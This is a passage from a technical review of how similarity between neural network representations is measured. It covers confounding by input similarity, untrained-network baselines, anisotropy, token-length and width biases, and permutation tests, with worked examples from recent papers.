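The formula does not include the individual weights, so two wide layers with different random weights will have almost identical similarity matrices, and a rank correlation between them will be close to 1. Adding more random layers pushes all the cosines towards 1 but keeps them in the same order.

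Similarities between images in an untrained vision network can stay close to the similarities between the input images themselves. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) tested whether similarity scores from vision networks reflect how people see differences in colour, size and shape in charts and other data graphics. With random weights, most of the networks did about as well as mean squared error, which compares the images pixel by pixel.

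An untrained language model inherits similarity from the words its inputs share. It starts with a random vector for each word or word fragment, so "cat" is no closer to "kitten" than to "tax". But two sentences that both contain "cat" share that vector, which makes their activations more alike.

Training can override the similarity inherited from the input. A network that learns to separate huskies from wolves has to produce dissimilar activations for images with very similar pixels. Inherited similarity is therefore usually strongest in the early layers.

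### A common cause of both matrices

In causal terms, the similarity matrix of the inputs influences both of the matrices that a researcher compares:

network A's matrix ← input similarity matrix → network B's matrix

A factor that influences two things and so makes them correlate is a confounder. Suppose that the entries of the two networks' matrices correlate at 0.60, and that each network's matrix correlates at 0.70 with the input matrix. If the networks had nothing in common except the input, and its effect was linear, their matrices would still correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. That leaves 0.11. The partial correlation expresses this remainder relative to the variation in each matrix that the input does not explain:

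(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.70) / ( √(1 − 0.70²) × √(1 − 0.70²) ) = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22

Regressing the input matrix out of each network's matrix and correlating the residuals gives the same number. The partial correlation is sensitive to the correlation with the input. It would be 0.31 if the correlation with the input were 0.65 instead of 0.70, and −0.11 if that correlation were 0.80.

When one model receives two matched sets, such as photographs and drawings, each set has its own pixel matrix, which influences the activations for that set. If the two pixel matrices correlate, as Singer and colleagues found for drawings and sketches, the activation matrices will tend to correlate too.

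### Regressing out the input

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed how badly similarity inherited from the input can mislead. They started with ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They made two copies with strong random noise added to every weight, and fine-tuned another copy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then gave the networks 20 CIFAR-10 images and compared their first layers with CKA.

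| Pair of networks | CKA | CKA after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two randomised networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned networks | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Before the correction, two networks with random weights measured as more similar than a network and its fine-tuned version. The correction reversed this order. The comparison used only twenty images, so the exact values matter less than the reversal.

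The correction has five steps.

1. Compute the input similarity matrix K⁰ with the same formula as for the activations (dot products for CKA, distances for RSA).
2. For each network's matrix K, find the multiple of K⁰ that fits it best, which is α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².
3. Subtract it, leaving the residual matrix K − αK⁰.
4. For CKA only, repair the residual matrix. It can have negative eigenvalues, which no table of dot products can have, so set them to zero and rescale the rest.
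5. Compare the two residual matrices with CKA, or with a rank correlation for RSA.

Like the original scores, the corrected scores do not change under rotation or uniform scaling. They are not quite partial correlations, because the regression has no intercept. The missing intercept makes no difference for CKA at step 3, because centring has already removed the average. In the RSA version, however, the distances are all positive, so the residuals can still correlate somewhat with the input distances.

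Cui and colleagues then tested whether the correction helps to tell trained networks from random ones. They trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the ImageNet network, block by block (a block is a group of two or three layers). Training on either dataset should produce similar detectors for edges and textures, so these pairs should score higher than pairs of random networks, at least in the early blocks. They made some random networks by adding very strong noise to the ImageNet network's weights, and others by shuffling those weights within each layer. The table gives the percentage of trained pairs that scored significantly higher than the random pairs, first for noise and then for shuffling.

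| Block | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 18 / 88 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 |
| 4 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Correcting CKA extends detection to the fourth block, and correcting RSA extends it to the second. From the fifth block on, the correction hardly helps. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs score much lower than the random ones, with or without the correction.

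There are two plausible explanations. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have different classes, so the deep blocks of the two networks may differ, leaving no similarity to detect. Or the influence of the input may have become too nonlinear by that depth for a single subtraction to remove. To explore the second possibility, Cui and colleagues regressed out the previous layer's matrix instead of the input's. In block 5, detection against shuffled networks rose from 4% to 78%, but against noisy networks it stayed at zero, and in block 4 it fell from 100% to 42%. Subtracting the previous layer's matrix also removes whatever the network had learned up to that point, so the score describes only what one more layer adds.

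The correction made the largest difference when Cui and colleagues compared scores from different stimulus sets. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and expected languages less like English to change the model more. They measured each language's similarity to English by how poorly a classifier distinguished the two. The rank correlation between this measure and the similarity between the original and fine-tuned models was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with corrected CKA. Four languages are very few for a rank correlation, but uncorrected CKA put them in roughly the wrong order. In a similar test with photographs, clip art, sketches and doodles, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.90.

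The correction had almost no benefit when all the networks received the same images and differed only in their random seed. The average correlation between CKA and similarity in accuracy on distorted images was 0.139 before the correction and 0.145 after it. This is expected because a fixed set of images adds roughly the same amount to every score and barely affects their ranking. The correction therefore matters more for a claim such as "these two networks are very similar" than for a claim such as "A is more similar to B than to C" on the same images.

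### Networks that have learned nothing

A simpler check is to repeat the whole analysis with random weights. In their paper on *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox for recording activations, Muttenthaler and Hebart (2021) recommend pretrained weights for studying what a model has learned and random weights for studying what its architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers) contributes alone. An untrained network receives the same stimuli and has the same architecture as the trained one. If both give the same similarity, the researcher has no evidence that learning produced that similarity.

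Comparison with an untrained network does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the input. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that untrained language models predicted brain responses to text surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture is itself somewhat brain-like. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the main dataset, in which people read short passages in a scanner, in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* A sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted the responses better than any combination of features that included the untrained GPT2-XL. After correction for multiple tests, adding the untrained model did not significantly improve predictions in any voxel, so its apparent success came from those two simple properties of the text.

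Comparing untrained networks only with one another can also mislead. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave language models 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models, against 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity among language models comes from architecture rather than learning. But the trained models might be similar to one another in different ways from the untrained ones, and the two averages cannot rule this out. To check, a researcher also has to compare trained models with untrained ones.

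Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, computed a similarity matrix for 22,248 photographs from the next-to-last layer of each of 162 vision models. They broke each matrix down into 50 dimensions, such as "animals" or "red things", and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in other models. A score of 0 means roughly chance agreement, and 1 means the dimension always reappears.

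| Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained models with one another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |
| Untrained networks with trained models | 0.047 |
| Pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise with trained models | 0.030 |

Untrained networks were about as similar to one another as trained ones were, but trained and untrained networks had almost no similarity to each other. The similarity among trained models in this layer therefore came largely from training. The comparison with pixels supports the same conclusion. Mahner and colleagues' score is strict because it requires individual dimensions to match one to one. Pixels would probably match earlier layers better.

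*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found the same pattern with nearest neighbours. Two randomly initialised copies of one vision architecture shared, on average, 83% of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Randomly initialised networks with different architectures shared fewer, and a pretrained network shared almost none with a random one.

Trained models sometimes predict brain data much better than untrained ones. In *Reason to Play* (2026), which used brain scans of people playing video games, trained Qwen 3.5 language models predicted the brain responses 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as the same architectures with random weights. A gap that large is much better evidence for learned structure than a permutation test, which an untrained network could also pass.

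"Untrained" can mean several things, and which meaning is used affects the result. In the third block of Cui and colleagues' networks, ordinary CKA detected every trained pair when the random networks had shuffled weights, but no trained pairs when they had noisy weights. Shuffling keeps the range of weight values that training produced, while strong noise replaces it. Reporting results for more than one version would be sensible.

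How researchers prepare the brain data can matter just as much. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, re-examined an earlier finding that a small untrained image network matched primary visual cortex (V1) better than a trained one. The untrained network's lead in rank correlation fell from 0.030 to 0.005 once Leutenegger subtracted each voxel's average response. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the untrained network was ahead by 0.116 with unnormalised responses, and it was ahead for all eight people. With the dataset's standard normalisation, it was ahead in none of 28 analyses.

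Correlation distance caused the untrained network's apparent advantage, which mostly reflected image contrast. When voxels differ in their average response, the correlation distance between an image that produces a strong response and one that produces a weak response is large, so the matrix mostly reflects response strength. In V1, response strength follows image contrast. Both networks' matrices also reflected response strength, the untrained network's more so. When Leutenegger removed response strength from the brain and network matrices, the untrained network went from leading by 0.116 to trailing by 0.009.

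An experiment can also show directly that learning adds similarity. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same images, varying only the labels. In some pairs, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In others, the two tasks partly overlapped, or both networks had to name the shape, digit and colour together. CKA rose as the tasks became more alike, and neither the images nor the architecture can explain this. However, the number of classes also grew with the overlap, from 8 or 10 to 800, so some of the rise may come from learning finer distinctions rather than the same ones.

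### Shared words in language models

For text, the most important low-level property is usually the words themselves. Recent tests suggest that a language model only partly discards information about them as it works out what a sentence means.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used sets of three sentences, each containing an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that has mostly the same words as the original but means something different. For example, the original "a black dog chases a white cat" has the paraphrase "a white cat flees from a black dog" and the distractor "a white dog chases a black cat". A layer passes if the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often failed at every depth, though less often in the later layers. Models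 trained specifically to judge sentence similarity were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name or other entity, but still struggled when it changed only an attribute such as colour or a relation such as who did what to whom.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recover each word from its activation vector. It was least accurate around the middle of the models, in the same layers that most often confused the distractor with the paraphrase. A researcher therefore can't rule out the influence of shared words just because a linear classifier recovers them poorly.

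*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found a similar effect for single words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Two uses of one word with different meanings, such as "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank", had more similar activations on average than two different words with the same meaning. The similarity did not come only from the models' input embeddings.

Translations have the same problem if the languages share word fragments. A multilingual model may use one token for "Gift" in both English and German, where it means "poison". *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) trained small bilingual models with controlled vocabularies. When the two languages shared only tokens with different meanings, those tokens became aligned in the middle of the model for some language pairs because both languages used them.

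Regression can also control for surface resemblance between stimulus sets. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether a classifier trained to detect one kind of grammatical error from a model's activations could detect it in other sentences. Sentences built to test the same error tend to resemble one another on the surface, and accuracy was higher between sets with more words in common. The classifiers still generalised within each type of error after the researchers regressed out shared words, differences in length and the average similarity of the activations, so surface resemblance did not account for the result.

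The same approach works for comparing English sentences directly with their translations. A researcher can regress the cosine similarity of every English–French sentence pair on the proportion of tokens the two sentences share, then check whether translation pairs still have higher residuals than other pairs.

### Choosing what to correct for

The input has many low-level properties, and each one gives a different similarity matrix. A researcher can include several of these matrices in one regression.

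| Stimuli | Property | How to compare two stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Pixel values | Distance between the images at the network's resolution |
| Images | Brightness and contrast | Differences overall and in each region |
| Images | Colour | Difference between colour histograms |
| Images | Edges and texture | Distance between the responses of filters for stripes of various widths and angles |
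| Images | Outline, size and position | Overlap between silhouettes |
| Text | Shared words and word fragments | Proportion of tokens in common |
| Text | Names, numbers and punctuation | Number of exact matches |
| Text | Length | Difference in the number of tokens |
| Text | Position in a longer passage | Whether both come at the same point |

Pixel distance, the usual measure of input similarity for images, is often a poor one. Shifting a pattern of black and white stripes sideways by the width of one stripe inverts every pixel. The pixel distance is then as large as possible, but the pattern looks the same, and a layer that detects stripes anywhere in the image would respond identically to both versions. Regressing out pixel distance would not remove this low-level similarity.

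The consequences can be large. In the earlier example, the two networks' matrices correlated at 0.60 with each other and at 0.70 with the input. Suppose that the true source of their inherited similarity is texture, and that the researcher corrects for pixel distance, which correlates at 0.70 with the texture matrix and is otherwise unrelated to the networks. Each network's matrix then correlates with pixel distance at only 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, and the partial correlation is

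(0.60 − 0.49²) / (1 − 0.49²) ≈ 0.47

instead of 0.22. More than half of the similarity that the researcher meant to remove is still there.

Leutenegger also fitted a regression to predict V1 responses from just two simple maps of each image, one of brightness and one of local contrast. In both datasets, those maps predicted the responses better than any of the trained or untrained networks. A study with only pixels or only an untrained network as its baseline could have missed this.

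Another concern is that the effect of input similarity may be nonlinear. Cui and colleagues checked for this by adding squares and higher powers of the input similarity to their regression. The fit hardly improved, except slightly in the deepest layers. This supports their use of a straight line, but only for pixel similarity, because no power of the pixel distance would show that the two striped patterns are alike.

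Regressing out the input also doesn't remove differences between the similarity matrices of networks that represent the stimuli equally well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give an example with four units, each of which responds most to one compass direction. These preferred directions are spaced 90° apart. Rotating all four by the same angle φ leaves the network equally good at representing direction, but the dot product between its responses to north and east becomes sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0° and 0.5 when φ is 45°.

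The correction can't remove this difference because it subtracts the same multiple of the input matrix from both networks' similarity matrices. For the four compass directions, the input matrix has 1 for each direction with itself, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for neighbours. The best-fitting multiple is α = 0.5 whatever the angle φ. Since the input matrix is 0 for north and east, the correction leaves their entry at 0 in one network and 0.5 in the other. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the difference between the residual matrices remains for any symmetry of this kind, as long as the stimuli and the input matrix share it. A low corrected score may therefore reflect a difference that has no effect on what the networks can do.

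### When correction removes too much

Surface features of a stimulus often correlate with its content. Ships are usually photographed against blue water and deer against green woodland, and sentences about football often contain the word "goal". A network that recognises ships by their shape and ignores the water will therefore still have a similarity matrix that correlates with colour. Regressing out colour then removes some of the similarity that comes from the network's representation of shape.

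Suppose that two networks respond only to content, and that each one's matrix correlates at 0.80 with the true content matrix because of unrelated quirks in the two networks. Their matrices correlate with each other at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and none of this comes from surface features. If content correlates at 0.70 with pixel similarity in these photographs, each network's matrix will correlate with pixel similarity at 0.56, and the corrected score will be

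(0.64 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.48

If the correlation between content and pixels were 0.95, the corrected score would be only 0.15. A researcher might conclude that the networks had little in common except pixel similarity, even though neither had used it.

Over-correction and true inheritance both give a high raw score, a high correlation with the input and a low corrected score, so these numbers alone cannot distinguish them. Adding more covariates makes over-correction more likely. Everything a network represents about an image is some function of its pixels, so a sufficiently flexible model of "input similarity" would include the content, and regressing it out would leave nothing. For text, the average of a sentence's word vectors is a borderline case, because it ignores grammar and word order but contains a good deal of the meaning. Feghhi and colleagues found that such word vectors,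 together with sentence length and position, explained most of the trained GPT2-XL's success in predicting brain responses. That is a strong argument against attributing this success to the model's grasp of context, but a weaker one against attributing it to the model's knowledge of word meanings.

Researchers should report the similarity score before and after correcting for covariates, and say which covariates they used and why they regard them as surface features. If the score hardly changes, those covariates are unlikely to explain it. If it drops sharply, the result is ambiguous, and the better remedy is to choose stimuli in which surface features and content do not go together, such as ships in dry dock and deer on a beach.

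## Similarity produced by vector geometry, sample size and layer selection

Two sentences with no words, topic or purpose in common can have activation vectors with a cosine of 0.95. Such a score can come from a direction that all of a layer's vectors share, from averaging over many tokens, from having few stimuli and many units, or from reporting the best of several hundred layer pairs, rather than from anything in the sentences or anything the network learned about them.

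### Vectors that lean the same way

Cosine is a poor guide to similarity in an anisotropic layer, where all the activation vectors lie on the same side of the origin. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) measured anisotropy in three code language models, using 7,735 solutions to programming-contest problems in 11 languages. The average cosine between randomly paired solutions ranged across layers from 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama, 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 to 0.98 in StarEncoder.

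To see where such numbers come from, write each activation vector as μ + u, where μ is the average over all stimuli and u is the part peculiar to one stimulus. If the u's all have the same length and are at right angles to μ and to one another, any two unrelated stimuli have the cosine

b = ‖μ‖² / ( ‖μ‖² + ‖u‖² )

which is 0.9 when μ is three times as long as u.

A single unit can account for most of μ. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units. For every stimulus, 999 of them take values of +1 or −1 at random, and the last one is always 100. The cosine between unrelated stimuli is then about 10,000/10,999, or 0.91, although the values of 99.9% of the units are unrelated from one stimulus to the next. Some language models, including the Gemma 3 family, have a few units whose activations are far larger than those of the rest.

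Diera and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a program, but averaging isn't the only cause of high baselines. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) used only the last token's vector for questions about invented authors, and the cosine between unrelated questions was still high.

Subtracting the average for non-partners, as Wu and colleagues did with English and Chinese sentences, removes the constant, but the remaining gap between partners and non-partners still depends on how anisotropic the layer is. If the u's of two partners have a cosine of c, their full vectors have a cosine of b + (1 − b)c, so the gap is (1 − b)c, which shrinks as b rises for the same c. With c at 0.5, the gap would be 0.13 in CodeLlama's least anisotropic layer (b = 0.74) and 0.015 in its most anisotropic one (b = 0.97).

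Diera and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which is based on Llama-2, is least anisotropic around its middle layers. In the translation experiments, Wu and colleagues, and also Tezuka and Inoue, found that the similarity gap between translations and non-translations was widest in the middle layers of several language models. Lower anisotropy in those layers could produce this peak even if c were the same in every layer. This is only a possibility, because Diera and colleagues studied different models and inputs, but dividing each layer's gap by 1 − b would test it.

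Subtracting μ from every vector before computing the cosine gives c directly, but the researcher has to decide which stimuli to average. In the earlier example of a two-unit layer, "the dog is asleep" had the vector (10, 1) in English and (−10, 1) in French, and "the dog is awake" had (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The mean of all four vectors is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing and the translations keep their cosine of −0.98. Subtracting each language's own mean turns both "asleep" vectors into (0, 1), with a cosine of 1. This second result supports the claim that the two languages have the same arrangement after a shift, but not that translations lie in the same place.

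Centring also has two smaller drawbacks. First, the centred vectors add up to zero, so if n of them have equal length, the average cosine between different stimuli is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten stimuli. Second, subtracting the mean removes only the constant part of a very large unit. If the unit in the example alternated between 70 and 130 instead of staying at 100, it would still contribute nearly half of each centred vector's squared length (900 out of 1,899). The cosine would then mostly show whether that one unit had the same value for both stimuli. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation prevents this, but it gives units that carry only noise as much weight as the others.

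### Longer inputs

Averaging over tokens adds an effect of length, which Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived from a simple model. Each token's vector is μ plus random noise that is independent from token to token and has variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The average over n tokens keeps μ intact, while the expected squared length of the noise falls from σ²d to σ²d/n. Independent noise vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two averages is close to ‖μ‖². For unrelated sequences of m and n tokens this gives

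cos ≈ 1 / ( √(1 + ρ/m) × √(1 + ρ/n) ), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

The cosine rises with the length of each sequence, whatever the sequences contain. Mitra and Kumar checked the formula on random vectors with d = 4096, ‖μ‖ = 10 and σ = 1, which makes ρ about 41. With these values, the cosine should be about 0.20 for two unrelated sequences of 10 tokens each and about 0.71 for two of 100 tokens each.

| Tokens in each sequence | Cosine with ρ = 41 | Cosine with ρ = 1 |
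|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

The synthetic values exaggerate how much the number of tokens affects cosine in a strongly anisotropic model. The derivation assumes that μ is much longer than the noise, but in the synthetic data the noise in a single token has a length of 64 and μ only 10, so two unrelated tokens have a cosine of 0.02. Mitra and Kumar note that this cosine often exceeds 0.5 in real models. At exactly 0.5, ρ is 1, and going from 10 tokens to 100 raises the cosine only from 0.91 to 0.99. More anisotropy means a smaller ρ, and the formula then gives cosines near 1 for any number of tokens, which contradicts their statement that the effect grows with anisotropy. The number of tokens makes the most difference when it is close to ρ.

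The tokens of a real sentence are not independent, because they share the sentence's topic and meaning. Averaging preserves this shared content along with μ, and it removes more of the surrounding noise when the sentence is long. Centring, which subtracts μ, removes the false similarity between unrelated sentences, so their scores will average about 0 at any length. Long translation pairs will still score higher than short ones, so centring doesn't make their scores comparable.

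Mitra and Kumar used 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They defined "Python proximity" as another language's similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the remaining languages. The ratio of the shorter solution's length to the longer one's accounted for 52% to 75% of the variation in Python proximity across four code models. Adding the depth of the programs' syntax and the proportion of shared tokens raised these figures by at most one percentage point. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio accounted for 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between translations over 442 English–French pairs and 33% over 428 English–German pairs.

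These results show that length matters, but they don't support Mitra and Kumar's explanation that Python appears to be a hub because its short programs inflate its similarity to other languages. Under their own formula, shorter sequences have lower cosines, so brevity should make Python look less central. With ρ at 41, a Python program of 100 tokens and a Java program of 200 would have a cosine of 0.77, while two unrelated programs of 200 tokens in Java and Go would have 0.83. Brevity should also make English look less central, since it usually needs fewer tokens than its translations.

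Caption length can affect cosine similarity even when the caption's vector is not an average. Mitra and Kumar compared 400 captions of different lengths with one image of random noise in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Length accounted for 21% of the variation in cosine similarity when the caption's vector came from its final token, and for less than 1% when it came from an average.

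Diera and colleagues controlled for solution length by matching it across programming languages. Average length ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. Before matching, the rank correlation between a language's average solution length and its similarity to English problem descriptions reached an absolute value of 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. They then kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the ratio between the longest and shortest language averages from about 6 to 1.6, and subtracted the mean. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were then closest to English in all three models, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest away. Shared words don't explain this order, since Java had the most tokens in common with the English descriptions.

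### What the earlier studies measured

Mitra and Kumar present their result as a problem for well-known claims that language models work internally in English, but their statement that these claims rest mainly on cosines between averaged vectors is largely inaccurate. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 prompts in other languages and applied the logit lens to its middle layers. This technique passes an intermediate activation vector through the model's final step, which turns it into probabilities for the next token. According to Diera and colleagues' summary, English words came out with high probability. The logit lens uses one token's vector at a time, without averaging vectors or taking a cosine between two texts, so the length formula doesn't apply to it.

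The same is true of *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* by Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), who used the logit lens on French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. They also pushed the activations in chosen directions, and directions computed from English text had more effect than those computed from text in the sentence's own language.

For code, Mitra and Kumar cite Kargaran and colleagues' *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) as evidence that models route through Python. But that paper reports that English and programming keywords appear in the middle layers, again under the logit lens. It also measured alignment between programming languages, and Diera and colleagues point out that Python was the least aligned with the others. Length and anisotropy could have affected the alignment results, but not the finding about English.

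### Wide layers and few stimuli

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing cosine with linear CKA. They applied it to tokens that appear in both members of a pair, such as names and numbers, with one row per token. The average score in Mistral-7B was 0.9997 for both English–French and English–German, and they conclude that convergence between the languages is real and almost complete. Judging this conclusion requires knowing the CKA score for unrelated tokens.

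Take two layers with d units each and n rows (stimuli or tokens), and let every unit's activation be independent noise with variance 1. If X and Y are their activation tables, each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n random products. Its average is 0, but its average square is n, so the numerator of CKA, ‖XᵀY‖², is about nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are each about n, and the other entries again have an average square of n. The denominator, ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖, is therefore about dn² + nd², which gives

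CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + nd²) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

A layer's similarity score against pure noise rises with the ratio of units to stimuli. With 1,024 stimuli, the score is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 units, 0.8 for 4,096 and 0.89 for 8,192.

Mitra and Kumar required only three shared tokens per pair. Mistral-7B has d = 4,096 units in each layer, so the chance score is 4,096/4,099, or 0.9993, for three tokens and 0.993 for 30. Real activations are correlated across units, so D, the effective number of dimensions, must replace d in the formula. With D = 100, the chance score for three tokens would still be 0.97.

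Other features of the analysis also push the score up. The CKA formula that Mitra and Kumar print does not subtract the mean, so the direction that all tokens share could by itself bring the two tables close to a perfect match. Tokens with the same spelling also usually start from the same input vector. Matching each token with the wrong partner and recomputing CKA would be the most direct check, but Mitra and Kumar report no such baseline. Length accounts for less than 1% of the variation in these scores, but this offers little reassurance because the scores hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 0.001 or less. Among their code models, CodeLlama-7B scored 0.65 and CodeLlama-13B scored 0.997, which is hard to interpret as a difference in convergence between two members of one family.

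Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call the effect of d/n the width confounder and show that it also inflates scores when two layers have something in common. In practice it makes larger models look more alike, since the number of stimuli usually stays the same while the layers get wider. The size of this effect depends on D. With 1,024 stimuli and D = 100, the chance score is 0.09, compared with 0.8 for independent units. The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width.

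### Skipping the self-comparisons

The numerator of CKA can also be written as Σ KᵢⱼHᵢⱼ, where K and H are the two layers' tables of dot products between stimuli. When the layers are pure noise, the terms with i ≠ j average 0, so all the spurious similarity comes from the n diagonal terms, which compare each stimulus with itself. Each of these is about d², and they sum to about nd². Ordinary representational similarity analysis omits the diagonal and subtracts the mean of the remaining entries, so its similarity score averages exactly zero over all possible shufflings of the stimuli.

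A correction for CKA builds on the same idea. If K̃ and H̃ are the tables with their diagonals set to zero, the quantity

( 1 / (n(n − 3)) ) × [ Σ K̃ᵢⱼH̃ᵢⱼ + (Σ K̃ᵢⱼ)(Σ H̃ᵢⱼ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σ kᵢhᵢ ]

where kᵢ and hᵢ are the sums of row i, estimates the numerator without bias. In other words, its average over many random samples of stimuli equals the value for the whole population. The last two terms do the work of centring.

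Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA as a whole, which is a ratio, has no unbiased estimator, and neither does squared Procrustes distance. They recommend studying a related quantity, the squared distance between the two centred tables, which does have one. If the recorded units are also a sample, as they are in a brain, the estimator must also leave out every term that pairs a unit with itself.

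The error of this estimate depends on ε = 1/n + 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of units recorded in the two systems. The variance is at most proportional to

(squared distance) × ε + ε²

and the complexity of the stimuli doesn't enter the rate. Photographs require no more samples than simple patterns, at least as far as this rate goes. The formula also shows where extra effort pays. With 100 neurons on each side, 10,000 images give an ε of 0.0201. With 200 neurons on each side and only 200 images, it is 0.015. Xiong and colleagues confirmed the pattern in image classifiers and in recordings from three visual areas of two monkeys, and advise keeping the numbers of stimuli and neurons roughly equal.

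Doubling all the activations in one network changes the distance, a problem CKA was designed to avoid. Two networks can therefore be far apart merely because one has larger activations.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers who compare two models seldom know in advance which layers correspond, so they often compute the similarity for every pair of layers and report the highest. Even if every pair has the same average chance score, the highest score will exceed that average, and the gap grows with the number of pairs. Suppose that chance scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The expected maximum is 0.15 for two models with 10 layers each (100 pairs) and about 0.165 for two with 32 layers each (1,024 pairs). Neighbouring layers have similar scores, which makes the real inflation smaller, but deeper models, which are usually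 also wider, still tend to get a higher maximum score by chance.

A permutation test can correct for width and layer selection together. Gröger and colleagues use the following version.

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest value, T.
2. Shuffle the order of the stimuli in the second model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Photograph 1 might now have the caption of photograph 562 as its partner.
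3. Recompute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the highest value again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example K = 200.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as T. The p-value is (1 + this count) / (K + 1), since the true order is itself one of the possible orders.
6. Sort all K + 1 values, including T, and take the one 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201.
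7. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

If one pair of models has a raw score of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80, and another pair has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, both have a calibrated score of 0.25. The shuffled data keep each layer's width, anisotropy and outliers, so the method works for any measure and needs no formula for chance similarity.

Errors in steps 2 and 3 can make the test too lenient or too strict. Testing each layer pair separately at the 5% level would make about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs appear significant. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with random data, scores calibrated pair by pair still rose as the networks got deeper. Shuffling each layer separately would make the test too strict, because it would break the resemblance between neighbouring layers and so raise the maximum similarity expected by chance.

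The permutation test assumes that any order of the stimuli would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. This assumption fails when stimuli come in groups, such as five captions of one photograph or ten sentences from one article, so researchers have to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups. Xiong and colleagues add that a baseline from shuffling doesn't correct the bias from sampling only some stimuli or neurons. They do recommend a permutation test for deciding whether their own distance measure is zero, a case in which the usual method of resampling the data becomes unreliable.

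A permutation test also doesn't control for confounds in the stimuli. If two networks respond only to the brightness of a photograph, their similarity matrices will match in the true order but not in the shuffled ones, and the result will be highly significant. This happens because shuffling removes the influence of brightness from the baseline, along with that of every other stimulus property. To test for similarity beyond brightness, a researcher could sort the photographs into groups of nearly equal brightness and shuffle only within each group. Brightness would then contribute about as much to the shuffled scores as to the true one.

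### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These problems all arose in a debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common model of the world, whether they learn from images or text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found that better language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models.

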